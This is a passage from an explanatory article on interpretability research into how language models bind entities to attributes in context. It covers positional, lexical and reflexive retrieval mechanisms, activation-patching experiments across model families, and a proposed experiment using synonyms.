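To test this, they averaged the difference between the vectors of second-pair and first-pair countries over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the countries' tags. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect, and swapping both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

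The tag doesn't record a word's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered only the positions that the attention heads assigned to the two names, the model's answers barely changed. The tags also worked across formats. In "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", the word after "Alice" is "and", so forward copying from her name wouldn't reach a country. Yet tags taken from three-pair texts in this format gave 87% accuracy when inserted into the original format, about the same as the original tags (88%). Without usable tags, accuracy was about 30%.

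Feng and Steinhardt found that, in a multiple-choice task, another model stored each option's letter directly with the option's text instead of relying on such tags.

### Passing on a position in the list

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced a similar lookup through the attention heads of Llama-7B. Each text placed seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F", and the model had to complete "Box F contains the". The object came before the label so that the model couldn't succeed by finding the longest identical passage and copying the token after "F", which was a comma.

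They found 72 heads that could do the task as well as the whole model. With all other heads ablated, accuracy stayed at 66%, compared with 14% for guessing. Information moves through these heads in four steps:

1. At the first mention of "F", heads collect information about its clause.
2. At "F" in the question, heads take up information from the earlier "F".
3. Other heads carry it to the end of the prompt.
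4. The last group uses it to attend to "apple" and copy it.

Patching showed that the heads in steps 2 and 3 mainly carry the object's position in the list. The model matches the two mentions of "F" before these steps, so an exact repetition could start the process even though the model later searches by position. In Zhou's experiment on lists of four facts, the patched activity also specified a place in the list.

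### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether position is enough when the list is longer. They distinguish three mechanisms by what the model stores at the end of the prompt:

- The positional mechanism stores the number of the pair that contains the queried entity, and retrieves the answer from the pair with that number.
- The lexical mechanism stores the queried entity, and retrieves the answer from the pair that contains it.
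- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer, and retrieves the answer if it occurs in the text.

In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made them lead to different answers by patching activity from a source prompt into a receiving prompt that had the same names and foods in a different arrangement.

| | Receiving prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
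| Pair 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer without patching | tea | pie |

They took the residual stream at the last token of the source prompt and inserted it at the same point in the receiving run. The source question is about Ann, who is in the second pair of the source prompt. If the activity stores "second pair", the model should answer "jam", which is in the second pair of the receiving prompt. If it stores "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it stores a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

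The model could also have answered "pie" because the patch contained the word itself. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source prompt with "cod", which didn't occur in the receiving prompt. The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next layer. The activity in the earlier layer was therefore a pointer that worked only if its target was in the receiving prompt, and the model retrieved the word itself one layer later.

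### Results for lists of twenty

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The lists had up to 20 groups, each with two or three entities, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two of the models did all ten.

Position almost fully determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the smallest Gemma model, it explained only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle, and the other models showed a similar pattern. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the indicated position, so the model still had imprecise information about position.

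The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence in the middle of the list. The model mostly used the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group. It mostly used the reflexive one when the answer came first, as "Ann" does for the question "Who loves pie?", because the vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about the later word "pie".

These percentages describe patched runs in which the mechanisms point to different answers, so they don't measure accuracy. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other two mechanisms, the model consistently gave the answer both pointed to. The results also held when each clause was worded differently, such as with "is stored in" or "ended up in", while the entities' names stayed the same.

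### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the model's score for the answer in group i:

score(i) = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single answer. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighboring answers. The curve's width σ depends on i_P and is greatest for middle groups. The lexical and reflexive weights can also vary with the group's place in the list.

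In the four-pair example, suppose position adds 2.0 to "jam", 1.2 to each of its neighbors "ale" and "pie", and 0.3 to "tea". If the lexical weight is 3 and the reflexive weight is 1, the scores are 4.2 for "ale", 2.2 for "pie", 2.0 for "jam" and 0.3 for "tea". A softmax converts these invented scores into probabilities of about 79%, 11%, 9% and 2%.

To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R and averaged the resulting probabilities. They measured the fit as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which gives 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows averages over the answer's three possible positions in a group, for the task about musicians.

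| Prediction | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Imprecise position only | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Every answer equally likely | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The contrast that Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasize, between 0.95 and 0.44, makes position look less useful than it is. For Gemma, allowing the position to be imprecise closes more than 60% of the gap without either of the other mechanisms. The fit also describes averages over many prompts, so it doesn't show that the formula predicts individual answers equally well.

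### Filler text between the pairs

To make the lists more like ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences without relevant entities, such as "this is a known fact". They tested the small Gemma model on a task about objects in boxes, with up to 500 tokens of filler between groups. The mixture of mechanisms changed little at first, but with more filler the lexical mechanism lost influence and answers at or near the indicated position became slightly more common. Position also became less precise, and with about 10,000 tokens of filler it carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group.

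This seems to conflict with evidence that repeated words matter most in long texts, such as the test with seven-digit codes. But the filler experiment measures how much the queried name influences the model when position points elsewhere, not whether the model can find a fact by that name. It also didn't test questions that describe the entity in other words, where the lexical mechanism might have weakened much more.

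### Different architectures and similar keys

The balance between the mechanisms also depends on how a model represents position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching on 22 models. Thirteen used standard rotary attention, which applies the same kind of position information in every layer. The other nine were newer hybrids that vary this information between layers or omit it from some. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in every standard model and in none of the hybrids. Its share ranged from 65% in the largest Qwen 2.5 model to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

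They also compared small models that differed only in architecture. In models that alternate between layers with a short attention window and layers that cover the whole text, removing position information from the whole-text layers reduced the positional share from 19.4% to 10.0%. The lexical share rose from 46.6% to 68.6%.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing lexical overlap. Each text contained four values, each labeled with a key of four arbitrary words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo". The question asked for the value of one key, and the other three keys had zero to three words in common with that key. The table gives accuracy in percent at 16,000 tokens.

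| Words shared between keys | Standard model | Hybrid without position in whole-text layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 97.0 | 88.2 |
| 1 of 4 | 90.8 | 73.0 |
| 2 of 4 | 84.6 | 57.4 |
| 3 of 4 | 70.8 | 52.6 |

A model that always chose the key sharing the most words with the question would get every question right, because only the correct key repeats all four words. The models instead made more errors as the wrong keys shared more words with the question, which supports the weaker version of the overlap account. Enouen and Galhotra describe the keys as increasingly similar in meaning, but they varied the number of identical words, and the combinations have no meaning as phrases. The evidence is limited because the models have only 665 million parameters, and because keys with more words in common have fewer words to tell them apart, which would make the task harder whatever lookup method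 a model used.

### Whether the key is a word or an entity

Here "lexical mechanism" means only lookup by the queried entity, though the name can suggest that the model compares strings of letters. Lee and colleagues define it by the entity's identity, and Enouen and Galhotra call it semantic. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, call it symbolic because they also work with images, which contain no words to match.

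The patching experiments can't show which description is right, because the question repeats the entity's exact name. When the source question is about Ann, the model could store either the word "Ann" or a representation of the person, and both would lead to "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried a source question about a name missing from the receiving prompt, such as "Max", and the model then relied on position alone. This shows that the stored key has to match something in the receiving prompt, but it doesn't distinguish the two descriptions, because a new name changes both the word and the person.

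A synonym would change only the word. The experiment could use occupations instead of names:

| | Receiving prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | The doctor loves ale | The baker loves ale |
| Pair 2 | The baker loves jam | The physician loves pie |
| Pair 3 | The pilot loves pie | The pilot loves jam |
| Pair 4 | The lawyer loves tea | The lawyer loves tea |
| Question | What does the lawyer love? | What does the physician love? |

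Position still predicts "jam" and the pointer still predicts "pie". The lexical mechanism can now produce "ale" only if a key made from "physician" matches "doctor".

Two comparisons would make the result interpretable. In one, the source prompt would say "doctor", so that the words match. In the other, it would say "gardener", which matches nothing. Suppose the model answers "ale" in 40% of runs with "doctor", 2% with "gardener" and 30% with "physician". The synonym then preserves (30 − 2) / (40 − 2), or about 74%, of the key's effect. A lower percentage would mean that the key depends more on the exact word.

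The source prompt needs "physician" in both the text and the question. If its text said "doctor", the model could connect the two words while reading the source prompt and store "doctor", which would then exactly match the word in the receiving prompt. The experimenter should also swap the two words, as in the earlier design with "bicycle" and "bike".

Even a strong effect might only show that "physician" and "doctor" have similar vectors. A translation would remove most spelling similarities, and a description such as "the person who treats patients" would make single-word matches less likely. If the effect persisted, the experimenter could disable concept induction heads to test whether they carry the key.

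For questions such as "Who loves pie?", patching the end of the prompt would be too late, because by then the model has already replaced the key with a pointer to the answer. The experimenter would have to intervene at the queried word instead. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, a 2026 paper, describes a suitable method, which swaps the pair tags at that word using vectors estimated from other entities. If this redirected the answer when the question said "pastry" and the text said "pie", it would imply that the synonym had received the tag of the right pair.

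No published study appears to have patched a model in this way with a synonym, a description or a translation. In the closest study, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the item assigned to a colored shape, first from text and then from pictures. With pictures, the model has to connect the word "red" in the question to a red shape, because the context doesn't contain the word. After this training, the model relied mainly on the queried color instead of position, even when the context was text again. Its accuracy on texts with more shapes than it had seen in training rose from 37.2% to 69.5%. But the patching that identified this change used text, where the color word appears in both the context and the question, so it doesn't show how the model connects a word to a picture.

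### From a repeated word to an index

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked attention between particular words. In the task about boxes, accuracy fell from 98% to 8% when the end of the prompt couldn't attend to the queried word in the question or the token after it. The information needed to find the answer therefore passes through the queried word.

The steps before that depend on word order. For "What is in Box Q?", where the object comes before the box in the text, the "Q" in the question has to attend to the earlier "Q". Blocking its attention to the earlier "Q" and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%, while blocking attention to other entities in the same clause had no effect. For "Which box is the medicine in?", where the answer comes after the queried word, accuracy stayed at 90% even when "medicine" in the question couldn't attend to any of the listed entities. In that case,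 the model can carry the queried word to the end of the prompt and use it to search.

A repeated word can lead the model to the right fact through a tag, a position or a pointer, even when the word that follows it is useless, so the overlap account doesn't depend on forward copying. The model must first use the queried word to determine which position it needs, so a large positional share doesn't show that words played little part.

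An imprecise index could also cause errors that neither account predicts. If the index gives only a pair's rough position, the model may answer from a neighboring clause, even when a clause farther away shares more words with the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed such answers in patched runs. Researchers could look for the same pattern in errors from ordinary runs, without access to the model's internals, by recording how far each wrong answer is from the right one and how many words its clause shares with the question.
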